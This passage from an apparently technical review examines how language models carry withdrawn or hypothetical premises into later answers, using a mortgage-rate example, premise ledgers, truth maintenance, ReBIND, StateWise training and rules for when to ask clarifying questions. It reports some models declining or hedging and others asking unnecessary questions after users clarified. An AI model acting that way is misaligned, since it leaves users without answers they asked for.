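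The self-critical review that Lampinen and colleagues added to the chakra conversation likewise undid only part of the shift, and left the margin for chakra questions no better than chance. It also lowered the margin on general science questions, although accuracy on them stayed at 94.8%. The researchers wonder whether playing the critic made the model less sure of its other answers. A brief, specific closing statement may therefore be safer than asking the assistant to review everything it got wrong, but nobody seems to have compared the two.

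Closing statements can still be useful. Ding's test gave the models only a bare correction, and it used raw text completion without the message format of a chat. A user who writes "my actual loan is still at 6%" at least puts the right figure closer to the next question. But the statement appears only once, and later messages can leave it far back in the conversation. A ledger avoids this by listing the current premises at every turn.

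### Instructions to set the premise aside

A user or developer can also tell the model to ignore the premise. Dutta and colleagues tested this on conversations in which Llama 3.2 3B had accepted a false claim. They repeated the original question and added "Answer now from your own knowledge, disregarding any prior claims". With the full conversation still in context, the model answered correctly in 16 of 46 cases. When they kept the instruction but replaced the conversation with just the question and a neutral acknowledgement, it answered correctly in 42. The same comparison showed no clear difference for the Qwen and DeepSeek models they tested.

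The instruction was present both times, so the comparison shows the added effect of removing the text, not how much the instruction helped. An earlier run with five models, 126 conversations and the same instruction gives a better idea of how the instruction fails. The models answered correctly 68 times, repeated the false claim 20 times, and declined to answer or hedged 36 times. Declining or hedging avoids carryover but leaves the user without an answer.

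Telling a model to ignore a framing can also change its behavior in unexpected ways. In *LLM Self-Explanations Fail Semantic Invariance* (2026), models rated a task as less unpleasant when they used a tool described as relieving strain. When the researchers told them to "treat tool language about strain or baseline as cosmetic", the ratings from Gemini and Grok still fell about as much as before. Claude Opus 4.5, which had used the tool 32 times without the instruction, stopped using it altogether. This setting is far from a mortgage calculation, but the outcome resembles over-correction, since the model gave up the tool when it only had to disregard the wording.

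Bhalla and Gligorić (2026), in *SWAY*, compared a plain instruction with a more structured one. They asked six models contentious yes-or-no questions, such as whether video games make children smarter, and added a remark that leaned one way or the other ("It is certainly the case" or "It is certainly not the case"). The remark contained no evidence, so a model with a settled view should give the same answer either way. They scored the effect as

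S = log₁₀ [P(yes, when the user leans towards yes) ÷ P(yes, when the user leans towards no)]

with a tiny constant added to each probability to avoid dividing by zero. A score of 0 means that the remark made no difference. If a model says "yes" to 80% of questions when the user leans towards yes and to 20% when the user leans towards no, the ratio is 4 and the score is 0.60. A negative score means that the model tends to contradict the user.

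The plain instruction included the sentence "Do not let the user's premise influence your final answer". It reduced the effect in some models without eliminating it, and it helped least when the user sounded most certain. It strengthened the effect in Llama 4 Scout and made Claude Haiku 4.5 disagree with the user more than it had before.

The structured version added ten worked examples of a five-step chain of reasoning. The model first states what the user's remark suggests and gives an initial answer. It then considers what it would answer if the user had suggested the opposite, judges the question from general knowledge, answers as if the user had assumed nothing, and gives its final answer. The final answer agrees with the user in half of the examples and disagrees in the other half, so a model can't follow the pattern just by disagreeing with the user.

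The scores below are for remarks that expressed certainty. Each untreated score is an average over the four kinds of phrasing Bhalla and Gligorić used.

| Model | Untreated | With the five-step chain |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.81 | 0.37 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.66 | 0.06 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 0.54 | 0.01 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.46 | −0.09 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.45 | 0.02 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −0.35 | −0.37 |

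The chain nearly eliminated the effect in four models and halved it in Gemma. But it introduced a bias in Claude Haiku when the user said only that something was "probably" the case. The chain moved Haiku's average score from almost exactly 0 to −0.24, which means that Haiku then answered "yes" a little over half as often when the user leaned towards yes as when the user leaned towards no.

Bhalla and Gligorić also checked that a model still responded to evidence with the chain in place. Claude Sonnet answered "yes" about 42% of the time when the user leaned towards yes. That rose to 57–59% when the prompt included evidence in favor, and fell to 28–32% when it included evidence against.

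The comparison favors the chain because the plain instruction required a one-word answer, while the chain gave the model room to reason and ten examples to copy. Some of the benefit may come from reasoning of any kind, so assistants that already reason before they answer might gain less. The remarks were also opinions about the question itself that the user never withdrew, whereas in carryover the user proposed the 3% openly and has since finished with it.

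The researchers did not measure frame use either. The chain asks the model to answer as if the user had assumed nothing, which during the 3% calculation would discard the rate the user wants. If a developer puts such an instruction in a system prompt, it will apply to every message and probably spoil hypotheticals. It belongs with the sincere question, after the frame has closed. Instructions to disregard outdated memories need a similar limit, so that they don't also suppress facts that are still true.

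For the mortgage, a version of the chain could ask the model to imagine that the earlier example had used 9% instead of 3%. The hypothetical payment would then have been $2,413.87, but the budget for the real loan should still be $1,798.65. If the draft budget would change with the supposed rate, the supposition is still affecting it. This check is easy to add to a single question, but it depends on the model correctly working out what it would have said, and no one has published a test of it on closed suppositions.

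## Keeping a record of which premises are in force

If every turn includes a ledger of the premises currently in force, the model doesn't have to infer from forty messages whether the 3% mortgage rate still applies. Someone or something else has to decide that instead, and an incorrect ledger can do more harm than not having one.

### The ledger for the mortgage

Keeping a ledger takes five steps:

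1. **Extract.** After each message, a person, a program or a model picks out what the conversation newly takes as given, along with any conclusions drawn from it.
2. **Store.** Each entry holds the original wording, its source, its frame, the entries it rests on and its status.
3. **Update.** When the user withdraws a premise, replaces it or closes a frame, the status changes and the entry stays.
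4. **Compile.** Before the next answer, the software writes a short statement of what is in force.
5. **Supply.** The software puts that statement into the model's input, either alongside the conversation or in place of it.

The last two columns below show each entry's status right after the 3% calculation and after the user has moved on to next year's budget.

| No. | Entry | Source and wording | Frame | Rests on | Frame open | Frame closed |
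|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $300,000 over 30 years | User: "a 30-year, $300,000 mortgage" | Real | – | In force | In force |
| 2 | Rate of 6% | User: "fixed at 6%" | Real | – | Set aside | In force |
| 3 | Rate of 3% | User: "What would it be at 3%?" | What-if A | – | In force | Closed |
| 4 | Payment of $1,264.81 | Assistant: "Your payment would be..." | What-if A | 1, 3 | In force | Closed |
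| 5 | $533.84 a month to spare | Assistant: "room for a bigger emergency fund" | What-if A | 1, 2, 4 | In force | Closed |

While the frame is open, the compiled statement could be "For this calculation: $300,000 over 30 years at 3%," so that the model uses the hypothetical rate. After the frame closes, the statement becomes "The user's loan: $300,000 over 30 years at a fixed 6%. No hypothetical is open." This gives the model the right rate for the budget without mentioning the wrong one.

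Entry 5 shows why the "Rests on" column is useful. The entry doesn't mention the 3%, but the column links it to entry 4, which rests on entry 3.

*5W1H+Which* (2026) proposes a similar structure for what-if questions. Each hypothetical branch has a fixed snapshot of the real facts, a change, a list of added assumptions, a scope and a set of outputs. Nothing in the branch can become a factual record without later independent evidence. If the user refinances at 3% next spring and mentions it, that message creates a new entry under "Real", and entry 3 stays where it is.

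An out-of-date ledger can be worse than none. *When LLMs Forget What They Believe* (2026) tested seven models in five scenarios in which the user revoked or changed a rule. Given only the dialogue, the models followed the old rule in one of 35 cases (2.9%). With an updated ledger, they never did. When the researchers deliberately supplied an out-of-date ledger, the models followed the old rule in 26 cases (74.3%), so the stale ledger caused 25 more errors, while the updated one prevented only one. This risk matters to any developer whose ledger might miss a closed frame, though 35 cases are too few to measure it precisely.

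### Truth maintenance

*Truth Maintenance Systems For Problem Solving* (Doyle, 1977) describes a program that attaches a justification to each of its beliefs. When a belief changes, the program re-evaluates every belief that depends on it. It can also keep a conclusion after dropping the hypothesis behind it, by storing the conclusion in conditional form. For example, "if the rate were 3%, the payment would be $1,264.81" stays true whatever the real rate is.

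Doyle's kind of system holds one consistent set of beliefs at a time, so moving between a hypothetical and the real world means revising the whole set. De Kleer (1986), in *An Assumption-based TMS*, removed that restriction by labelling each conclusion with the sets of assumptions under which it holds. In the mortgage case the labels would be:

$1,264.81: {$300,000, 30 years, 3%}
$1,798.65: {$300,000, 30 years, 6%}

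Each question has its own set of assumptions, and a conclusion is available if its label is a subset of that set. The real budget question has the set {$300,000, 30 years, 6%}, so $1,798.65 is available and $1,264.81, which depends on a 3% rate, is not. The system doesn't have to retract the 3% figure. If the user returns to the 3% case, the question's set changes and that figure becomes available again without a new calculation. Because the system can hold both figures at once, it can easily compare them when the user asks how much refinancing would save.

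These systems relied on a problem-solving program to report its inferences as justifications. A chat transcript has no such reports, so a model has to guess the justifications from the text. *Keep Your Receipts* (2026) argues that, for truth maintenance in general, researchers worked out long ago how to trace the effects of withdrawing a premise when the justifications are correct, but language models supply correct justifications unevenly. *PACMI* (2026), which applies truth maintenance to an AI agent's memory, took its dependency links from annotations and left extracting them from raw text to future work. *Memories That Outlive Their Reasons* (2026) uses a model to extract them for records that an agent keeps between sessions.

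### Tracing an answer to earlier commitments

*Grounded Continuation* (He, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system of this kind built for live conversations. A language model, called the interpreter, reads each message and identifies which of eight operations it performs: making an observation, putting forward a hypothesis, supporting one, undermining one, revising a claim, introducing something new to consider, settling a matter, or asking a question. A conventional program then updates a dependency map, which gives each claim a list of the claims it rests on and one of four labels: active, weakened, abandoned or resolved. Active and resolved claims are in good standing.

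To check a draft answer, the program starts at the claim the answer makes and follows the links to everything beneath it. Write Dep*(c) for claim c together with all the claims it rests on, directly or indirectly, and S for the set of claims in good standing. The answer is grounded if

Dep*(c) ⊆ S

and the program stops at the first claim that fails. Suppose a draft advises the user to put the spare $533.84 a month into an emergency fund. The program goes from the $533.84 to the $1,264.81 payment, and from there to the 3% rate. If the map labels that rate as abandoned, the program flags the advice, and the software can ask the model to try again.

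The program can also follow the same links backwards. When a premise is withdrawn, it collects the claims that rest on that premise, then the claims that rest on those, until it finds no more. Stopping after one step would catch the $1,264.81 but miss the $533.84. He and colleagues compared the two methods on 64 invented withdrawals with known dependencies. One step found exactly the right set in 13 cases, and the full search did so in all 64. Without the program, GPT-4o got all 64 right from a short extract and 61 from the full 51,000-token record. The program's advantage over GPT-4o is mainly speed and cost, since a search takes less than a microsecond.

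These guarantees concern the map, and the map can be wrong about the conversation. The method also has no label for a supposition. Its "hypothesis" is a guess that might be true, such as an engineer's idea about what crashed a server, and it enters the map as active. The 3% rate would presumably enter the same way, and an answer resting on it would count as grounded until the interpreter recorded its withdrawal. If the user ends the hypothetical just by asking about next year's budget, the interpreter may never record one. Even a plain restatement may not be enough, because the interpreter's rules treat an implicit restatement with a new value as another observation and keep the old claim. The method could also flag a correct answer from general knowledge, because it counts any draft that matches no claim in the map as ungrounded.

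The method helps when conversations state their revisions clearly. ReviseQA is a logic test that edits the facts seven times and asks each time whether a conclusion still holds. GPT-4o answered correctly after all seven edits in 16.1% of scenarios when it read the raw text, 24.2% with ordinary retrieval, which fetches the most relevant statements, and 34.8% with facts chosen through the dependency map. Those runs used the test's own structured list of edits, but having GPT-4o extract the edits from raw text changed the results by about two percentage points at most.

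BEAM, a set of long open-ended conversations, is closer to ordinary chat. On questions whose evidence included a premise that the conversation later revised, the average score was 0.249 with the map and 0.202 with retrieval. On questions where every premise still held, it was 0.347 with the map and 0.353 with retrieval. The second comparison detected no significant loss on any of the five models, which is reassuring about side effects. However, it doesn't measure frame use, because no one asked the model to reason inside a supposition.

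The interpreter is the weak point in less orderly talk. He and colleagues wrote a 13-turn conversation among engineers debugging a system and compared four models as interpreters. On the four turns where a claim's standing changed or something new came into consideration, the best model assigned exactly the right operations only half the time. Four turns is a tiny sample and the models date from 2024 and 2025, but the result is relevant because the turn that closes a frame is of this kind. Interpretation also uses many tokens at first. Processing a 32,000-token stream of facts took 494,700 tokens, which the system recovered through shorter prompts only after about 15 questions, and many chats end before then.

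### Withdrawn requirements in code

*Dead Text or Binding Clause?* (Zhu, 2026) describes how a model may keep obeying a requirement after the user withdraws it. Zhu calls this revocation inertia or relapse. In one test, a model wrote the function that the user had cancelled, with the comment "This was removed as per the latest instruction" inside it.

ReBIND, Zhu's remedy, keeps a ledger with an entry for each requirement. Each entry records the requirement's meaning, the wording given to the model, its position, a history of tests and repairs, and a reference to a small program that checks whether an answer meets it. When the user withdraws a requirement, ReBIND marks its entry with a tombstone, which keeps it on record as no longer in force. ReBIND then compiles the remaining requirements into a numbered list under a description of the task. The model receives this list instead of the conversation,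 so its input doesn't mention the withdrawn requirement.

ReBIND can also measure how much influence each clause has. The adherence of clause C under a full specification S is

A = P(answer passes C's check | S)

and its behavioral effect is

B = A − P(answer passes C's check | S with C replaced by neutral text of the same length).

Suppose a model adds a required function in 95% of answers when the clause is present and in 5% when filler replaces it. Then A is 0.95 and B is 0.90, so the clause accounts for most of the additions. If the model adds the function 95% of the time either way, B is 0 and the clause is redundant. If both rates are 5%, the clause is inert, and a negative B means the clause makes the model less likely to add the function. Replacing the clause with filler keeps the layout the same, so position and length can't explain the difference. A tester could do the same with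 a closed supposition by replacing the 3% exchange with neutral text and checking whether the budget changes.

This measurement also helped predict relapses. Given one dialogue that later relapsed and one that did not, it ranked the first as riskier about 90% of the time. But each diagnosis took an average of 21 samples, and running it on each task used about 15 times the resources needed to solve the task.

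Zhu's main tests used 67 problems from HumanEval, a set of Python programming exercises with automatic tests. A scripted user asks for a solution, adds two, five or eight requirements for extra helper functions, which can be empty, and then cancels one of the requirements. In the "delayed" version, unrelated requests come before the cancellation. Qwen3-8B, a small open model, relapsed as follows when it was given the script itself.

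| Added requirements | Cancelled immediately | Cancelled after a delay |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.7% | 1.1% |
| 5 | 10.5% | 23.8% |
| 8 | 30.4% | 40.3% |

Zhu tested up to eight extra turns after the cancellation, and they made no detectable difference. With ReBIND's compiled list, the model never relapsed in 2,968 usable answers.

That result is striking, but the model could not return to the cancelled requirement because it was no longer anywhere in the input. The remedy combines a ledger with a clean context. The scripts contained only user messages, so the model also had no earlier replies of its own to copy. The experimenter knew exactly what had been cancelled, whereas software in a real chat would first have to detect the cancellation.

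A second experiment separates some of these effects. Each arm had the same token budget and up to three attempts. When the checker had no access to the record of cancellations, 25.0% of final answers relapsed. When it had access and could send the model a report of violations, the rate fell to 2.5%. Compiling the list in advance brought it to zero. Most of the benefit therefore came from knowing what the user had cancelled and checking for it. This works well for a function name or a budget figure, but an invented history that influences a whole essay would be much harder to check by program.

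ReBIND used 1.49 times as many tokens per finished task. In a separate comparison, compiling the list lowered the score for meeting current requirements by 3.4 points and raised the share of answers that could not be read as code from 0.2% to 6.0%. ReBIND would still be ahead if every unreadable answer were counted as a relapse.

Stronger models may not need this remedy. Qwen3-Max never relapsed in 600 answers, nor did Kimi K2.7 Code in 594. In a pilot, the compiled list made Kimi return an empty answer 20% of the time, even with a larger output allowance, so for that model the list had only a downside. But in Intent-Eval, another strong model, GPT-5.6 Luna, used a pay rate that the user had proposed and rejected. A number that every later step of a calculation needs is harder to leave out than an empty function that nobody wants.

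### Asking the model to keep its own record

Instead of building an external ledger, a developer could tell the model to write its own before each answer. Varshney and Yadav (2026) tried this with Llama 3.1 8B in *StateWise*, and it made things worse.

Their conversations are about formatting rules. A user might ask for an answer in capitals and under 80 words, drop the capitals, ask about something else, and then return to the task. If the next answer is 70 words long and in capitals, it follows the one active rule and also the one withdrawn rule. The two main scores are

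persistence = active rules followed ÷ active rules
relapse = withdrawn rules followed ÷ withdrawn rules.

Relapse leaves out rules that an answer would often satisfy by accident, such as a ban on the word "very", which is absent from about 95% of Llama's ordinary answers.

In 240 conversations, telling the model to write out the active and withdrawn rules before answering lowered persistence from 0.793 to 0.587 and raised relapse from 0.109 to 0.162. The share of error-free conversations fell from 27.5% to 8.8%. The model's record exactly matched the true one on 0.3% of turns. Exact matching is a strict standard, but the model also omitted rules, confused one kind with another, mistook parts of the task for rules, and always left the list of withdrawn rules empty, which made that list useless.

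Varshney and Yadav then gave the model a perfect ledger, compiled from the script that generated each conversation, so that it didn't have to keep the record itself. The next table uses a different set of 300 conversations, so its baseline differs slightly. These conversations contain 18 kinds of rule, six of which never appeared in training. The last four rows show trained versions of the model.

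| Llama 3.1 8B with... | Persistence | Relapse |
|---|---|---|
| No ledger | 0.799 | 0.130 |
| Perfect ledger of active rules | 0.877 | 0.148 |
| Perfect ledger that also names withdrawn rules | 0.871 | 0.380 |
| Training on single messages with rules | 0.847 | 0.164 |
| StateWise, stage 1 | 0.841 | 0.254 |
| StateWise, stages 1 and 2 | 0.853 | 0.246 |
| StateWise, all three stages | 0.834 | 0.094 |

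The ledger of active rules helped the model remember what it still had to do, but it did not clearly affect relapse, since 0.130 and 0.148 are within each other's margins of error. ReBIND got a perfect score, but it replaced the conversation, whereas Varshney and Yadav put the ledger before each user message and kept the conversation, including the withdrawn rules. The models and tasks also differed, so the comparison isn't clean. The most likely explanation is that a correct list of current premises does little to stop the model from following a withdrawn one it can still see.

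The mortgage case should be somewhat easier than the formatting case. When the 3% premise ends, the ledger can list 6% as a competing value for the same quantity. A withdrawn formatting rule often has no replacement, so the ledger simply no longer includes the rule about capitals.

### Training a model to keep a record and obey it

StateWise trains a model in three stages. In the first, the model learns from about 9,200 examples of three kinds: following rules in a single message, summarizing a conversation as a list of active and withdrawn rules, and writing an answer when given the correct list. In the second, the model produces both the list and the answer for new conversations. A program keeps a turn only if the list is exactly right and the answer follows every active rule and none of the withdrawn rules that count towards relapse. The model then trains on the 9,920 turns that passed.

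After these two stages, the model wrote a perfect list on 92% of turns with familiar kinds of rule and on 51% of turns in the set with unfamiliar kinds. But relapse nearly doubled, from 0.130 to 0.246. The model could write that the user had withdrawn a rule and then follow it anyway.

Varshney and Yadav attribute this to a gap in supervised training. The filter discards answers that relapse, so the model trains only on good answers. It learns to make those more likely but gets no signal that following a withdrawn rule is a mistake, and it gets a lot of practice at following rules. The result for single-message training supports this explanation, because that training involved no withdrawals and relapse still edged up to 0.164. Training a model to follow rules may also make it more likely to follow withdrawn ones. On Qwen2.5-7B, however, the first two stages left relapse about the same (0.230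 before, 0.220 after).

The third stage supplies the missing signal through direct preference optimization, a method that trains on pairs of answers to the same input. For a preferred answer y⁺ and a rejected answer y⁻, the main part of the quantity to minimize is

−log σ( β [ log(π(y⁺)/π₀(y⁺)) − log(π(y⁻)/π₀(y⁻)) ] )

where π is the probability under the model in training, π₀ is the probability under a frozen copy from the end of stage two, σ is the logistic function, and β (here 0.1) controls how strongly the frozen copy holds the model back. Minimizing it makes the preferred answer more likely relative to the rejected one. In about 70% of the 931 pairs, the rejected answer followed a withdrawn rule. In the rest, it broke an active one. The model had written all of these answers itself, and programs had labelled them.

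Training on these pairs took 17 minutes and cut relapse from 0.246 to 0.094. The model's lists of rules did not become more accurate, so it had learned to act on a record it could already write. This doesn't show whether the written record is necessary, and some training methods don't use one.

Swapping the labels of half the pairs left relapse at 0.242. Using only pairs about active rules raised it to 0.284, while using only pairs about withdrawn rules lowered it to 0.142. Rewarding a model only for following current instructions could therefore make carryover worse.

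The improvement over the untrained model was less certain in other tests. Relapse fell from 0.230 to 0.144 on Qwen2.5-7B, and from 0.168 to 0.134 on reworded conversations. When the researchers repeated the Llama training with a new random seed, it fell from 0.124 to 0.097, a difference small enough to be due to chance. All three runs still raised the share of error-free conversations, by 10 to 19 points.

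The trained model did worse on other tests. Its accuracy on IFEval, a benchmark of single prompts with checkable instructions, fell from 72.5% to 66.0%. Most of that loss came before the preference stage, as accuracy was already down to 66.7% after stage two. On the third turn of Multi-IF, where instructions accumulate and the user never withdraws any, accuracy fell from 40.0% to 33.6%. On general questions, a small judge model rated the trained model's answers better than the original's 5% of the time, worse 15% of the time, and tied the rest of the time.

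The drop on Multi-IF might suggest that the model had learned to let go of instructions too readily. A more likely cause is narrow training, because most of the benchmark's instruction types were not among the 12 that the model practiced, and persistence on the researchers' own test was slightly above the original's. Mixing general instructions into the training might help, but Varshney and Yadav did not try it. They did try blending the trained and original parameters:

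θ = θ_original + α(θ_trained − θ_original)

With α at 0.5, IFEval accuracy recovered to 70.6%, but relapse went back up to 0.152. The blend also had the highest share of error-free conversations, 41.3%, because it followed more of the active rules. Which version is better depends on whether forgetting an active instruction or following an old one does more harm.

StateWise and ReBIND both deal with requirements that a user sincerely sets and then cancels. Neither tests whether a model can still calculate at 3% while the user wants it to, so none of these scores measures frame use.

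### Who should keep the ledger

The evidence is against having a small model keep the record if it hasn't been trained to do so and also has to answer the question. It doesn't rule out using a current large model, which would surely keep a better record than Llama 3.1 8B. But a developer should test whether the model follows the record separately from whether the record is accurate, since StateWise's second stage produced good records but worse behavior.

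A separate model can do the extraction, as in *Grounded Continuation*, so that the answering model only has to answer. This uses extra tokens and adds a second source of mistakes. If the software has a form or button for what-if calculations, as a mortgage website easily could, it can record when the hypothetical starts and ends without a model having to guess. In an open-ended chat, the user is the best authority on what is hypothetical, so showing them the compiled statement ("Using your actual rate, 6%") gives them a chance to correct it.

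### Whether to show withdrawn premises to the model

StateWise's results suggest hiding withdrawn rules from the model. Naming them under a "do not follow" heading raised relapse from 0.148 to 0.380. Other studies of negative instructions point the same way. Mann, Saxena and Tandon (2025) found in *Don't Think of the White Bear* that telling a model not to mention something can make it more likely to come up, especially after a long or meaningful distraction. In *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026), naming a forbidden word raised its probability in just over a quarter of the cases where the model went on to use it. *The Attentional White Bear Effect in Transformer Language Models* (2026) looked at internal activity and found a milder pattern. A concept the model was told to suppress left a weaker trace than one mentioned normally, but a far stronger trace than one never mentioned. On that evidence,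 writing "not 3%" is usually no worse than writing "3%", but leaving the figure out is much better.

Zhu, however, found that mentioning a withdrawn premise can help. When he added one sentence to the script reminding the model that the user had revoked a named requirement, relapse fell from 13.5% to 8.7%. An irrelevant reminder of similar length had no such effect (14.0%). Relapse was lower still, at 4.7%, when he told the model that the named function was no longer needed and what the code should contain instead. Zhu's reminder covered one requirement and appeared once, whereas Varshney and Yadav repeated a list before every message. Either difference, or the choice of model, might explain the opposite results.

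For a closed supposition, the safest wording gives only the current value, as in "The rate is 6%." The software can keep the tombstone in its own copy of the ledger because, as *PACMI* points out, a superseded record is still the right answer to a question about the past. If the user asks what payment they looked at earlier, the software can retrieve the $1,264.81 for that answer, with its frame attached. A trained model may not need the old value left out, since StateWise's first-stage model relapsed about as often whether or not its own list named the withdrawn rules.

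### Closed frames that may reopen

Ten minutes after finishing with the 3% example, a user may ask, "And the total interest in that case?" The right answer is about $155,000, based on the 3% rate, and an assistant that insists on the real rate would be over-correcting. The record therefore needs separate statuses for "closed" premises, which the user may return to, and "withdrawn" premises, which the user has rejected. If the user had typed 3% by mistake and corrected it to 3.5%, the record should mark 3% as withdrawn, and the assistant should take a later "in that case" to mean 3.5%.

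Designers of older dialogue systems faced the same problem. *A Frame Tracking Model for Memory-Enhanced Dialogue Systems* (2017) contrasts state tracking, which overwrites the old value when a user wants something different, with frame tracking, which opens a new frame and keeps the old one so the user can compare the two or switch back. In *Frames* (2017), a collection of conversations about choosing travel packages, people switched between frames 979 times.

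The recent systems differ in how they treat a premise that is asserted again. StateWise revives a withdrawn rule if the user adds it again. He and colleagues never restore an abandoned claim, and they give a repeated assertion a new entry with its own support. Making a new entry suits facts, because a repeated claim should have fresh evidence. For a hypothetical, reviving the whole frame is more convenient, since the user expects the $300,000, the 30 years and the $1,264.81 to come back along with the 3%. De Kleer's labels allow this without changing the entries.

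The hard part is recognizing that a user has gone back to an earlier frame. *Frames* gives the example of someone who asks which package leaves soonest, a question that contains no value from any earlier frame. "What would that come to over a year?" has the same problem, because "that" could be the 3% payment or the real one. Even a complete and accurate ledger wouldn't settle which, since it would contain both.

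## Asking about a premise, or checking it, before answering

Suppose a user has just read that the payment at 3% would be $1,264.81, and then asks, "OK, so what should I budget for next year?" The user might be planning to refinance or might have finished with the example, and the model receives the same messages in both cases. A better model might estimate the odds more accurately, but it still couldn't know which was true, so the assistant has to guess, give both answers or ask.

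### What a useful question looks like

"Your actual 6% rate, or the 3% case?" is a good question because it names both readings, the user can answer it in a word, and the two answers lead to different budgets. *Proactive Service Agents* (2026) makes the last of these a formal condition, under which a question has no value as information if the answer would change neither the assistant's beliefs nor the merits of its options. Asking whether to round to the nearest dollar would not settle which rate applies. "Could you clarify?" leaves the user to work out what is unclear, and "What is your interest rate?" makes them repeat what they have already said.

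A question about the frame can also be worth more than a question about a single detail. *When to Ask a Question* (2026) models a user with several two-way preferences and gives each question a penalty equal to the benefit of getting one more preference right. A question that settles only one preference is then never worth asking, because a guess is right at least half the time. The question has to help with other preferences too, as "6% or 3%?" does, since the reply settles the budget, the total interest and the amount left over for savings.

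### Giving both answers

The assistant can save a turn by answering for both cases: "At your actual 6%, budget $1,798.65 a month. At 3%, it would be $1,264.81." Each figure must be labeled with the case it belongs to. *5W1H+Which* similarly requires what-if answers to identify which conclusions follow from existing facts and which depend on added assumptions.

Answering both readings works well when there are two and the answers are short. Two versions of a full household budget would be tedious to read, and an assistant that is about to set up a bank payment can set up only one. A double answer also puts $1,264.81 back into the conversation, where the assistant could reuse it in a later reply. A system could choose case by case. According to *Proactive Service Agents*, AQuA does this for questions about images by inferring the meaning, listing the possibilities or asking, depending on how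 ambiguous the question is.

A labelled guess is even shorter. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) treats an action as a source of information, because the user may correct it, and compares acting on that basis with asking first. If the assistant replies "At your actual 6%, budget $1,798.65", a user who wanted the 3% case can correct it in a few words. A user who has forgotten the example would have no reason to object to "$1,264.81" alone.

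### When to ask

Let p be the probability that the frame is still open, and C the cost of a wrong answer. The two possible guesses then have these expected costs:

using the real rate: p × C
using the supposed rate: (1 − p) × C

The assistant should ask if the loss from asking is below the smaller of the two expected losses from guessing. If p is 0.3 and C is 10, the expected loss is 3 for using 6% and 7 for using 3%, so 6% is the better guess, and asking is worthwhile only if its loss to the user is below 3. With the same C, a question with a loss of 1 is worthwhile whenever p is between 0.1 and 0.9, and a question with a loss above 5 never is. The double answer can be compared in the same way. If the loss from reading the extra sentence is 0.5, the double answer is better than a guess at p = 0.3 and better than any question with a loss above 0.5.

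The two mistakes rarely do equal harm, though. A user who wanted the 3% case but gets an answer labelled "at your actual 6%" loses a few seconds, a harm we might score as 1. A user who wanted a real budget but relies on the 3% figure is short by $533.84 every month, which we might score as 10. At p = 0.3, the expected harm of using the real rate is only 0.3, so a clarifying question is almost never worth asking. The real rate remains the better guess until p passes 91%. For sincere-sounding questions about money, a labelled answer at the real rate is a sensible default unless the user is plainly still working through the example.

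The rule also assumes that the answer will be right once the user has replied. If it is still wrong one time in ten, that adds an expected cost of 1, so in the first example the question would have to cost less than 2 to be worthwhile.

Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, give the general form of the rule:

value of asking = Σ P(reply) × V(beliefs after that reply) − V(current beliefs)

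Here V is the expected value of the best available action, and the sum runs over the possible replies. In the first mortgage example, the best guess is worth −3 and a clear reply would raise that to 0, so the question is worth 3. The assistant subtracts a penalty for asking from each question's value, then asks the question with the highest result, or acts if no result is positive. *Act or Clarify?* (2026) uses a closely related quantity, expected regret, to model when people ask for clarification.

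To apply the rule, Dong and colleagues prompt a model to estimate the probabilities, simulate each possible reply and estimate again. They tested this method with GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash on a guessing game, medical diagnosis, flight choice and online shopping. The method matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternative in 18 of 20 settings. In one alternative, the model asked a question whenever its confidence fell below a threshold, whatever the stakes. The same degree of doubt might justify a question about a diagnosis but not one about which animal a player has in mind.

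For a supposition, whether to ask before answering depends entirely on the estimate of p. Nobody appears to have measured how well models judge whether a user is still speaking hypothetically.

### How often models ask, and what it costs

*ClarifyMT-Bench* (Luo, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether ten models would ask or answer in 6,120 short dialogues that began with an ambiguous request. Simulated users replied to a clarifying question in one of six ways, such as precisely, vaguely or by refusing to say more. The paper concludes that models tend to answer too early, especially as a dialogue goes on. By the third turn, when the users had still not given a usable reply, Qwen 2.5 7B made the right choice 20.9% of the time, GPT-4.1 55.9% and Gemini 2.5 Flash 79.7%.

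But some models had the opposite fault and often failed to answer when they should have. After the user gave a precise reply, Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered only 36.8% of the time and Gemini 2.5 Flash 48.7%. When the user declined to clarify, they answered 35.6% and 14.5% of the time. An assistant like that would keep asking about the mortgage rate after the user had said "6%" or told it to get on with the calculation. A developer should therefore check whether a model already asks too many questions before telling it to ask more.

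Luo and colleagues also built ClarifyAgent, which extracts what the user has said, guesses the type of user, tracks which details are missing or contradictory, and then chooses whether to ask a question. It raised accuracy from 71.2% to 88.4% with Llama 3.1 8B and from 57.9% to 88.0% with Qwen 2.5 7B, but it needs five model calls per turn. With Qwen, accuracy after precise replies fell from 96.6% to 85.3%, so the agent asked cooperative users some unnecessary questions.

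*One More Turn, Less Regret* (Ta, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) presents RegretBench, a benchmark that gives a model 1 point for identifying what the user meant, then subtracts a penalty for the text it wrote and further penalties for unhelpful questions. The table gives results for five of the models on factual questions, with cooperative simulated users.

| Model | Questioning turns per conversation | Correct meaning | Score |
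|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.38 | 83.9% | 0.66 |
| GPT-4.1 | 1.20 | 79.3% | 0.66 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 2.14 | 79.5% | 0.44 |
| K2-V2 | 0.002 | 39.1% | 0.27 |
| K2-Think V2 | 4.08 | 74.5% | −4.24 |

K2-V2 almost never asked questions and was usually wrong, while about one question per conversation was enough for GPT-4.1. K2-Think V2 asked far more questions but did no better, although its very poor score mostly reflects how much text it generated. The score penalizes only the assistant's text and ignores the user's time, which matters most in the decision rule.

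Better evidence on that drawback comes from people. M R, Cherep and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction*, trained Qwen3-8B to ask about images that users wanted it to create. They took a detailed description, hid some of the details and rewrote the rest as a short request. A simulated user who knew the full description answered the model's questions but volunteered nothing, and sometimes lost patience. Training rewarded the model for the share of hidden details it recovered. In a preregistered study with 76 people and 456 sessions, the trained model helped users match a reference image more closely, with fewer questions and in less time.

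Asking at the right time doesn't guarantee a good answer. In *Clarification Is Not Enough* (2026), a trained Qwen model chose correctly between asking and answering 93.6% of the time, but only 33.6% of its final answers were right. Lack of knowledge explains much of this, since the model got only 37.9% right on questions that needed no clarification. On ambiguous questions, it got only 15.6% right. Accounting for a mortgage payment in a budget takes no obscure knowledge, but a tester should still score the budget as well as the model's question.

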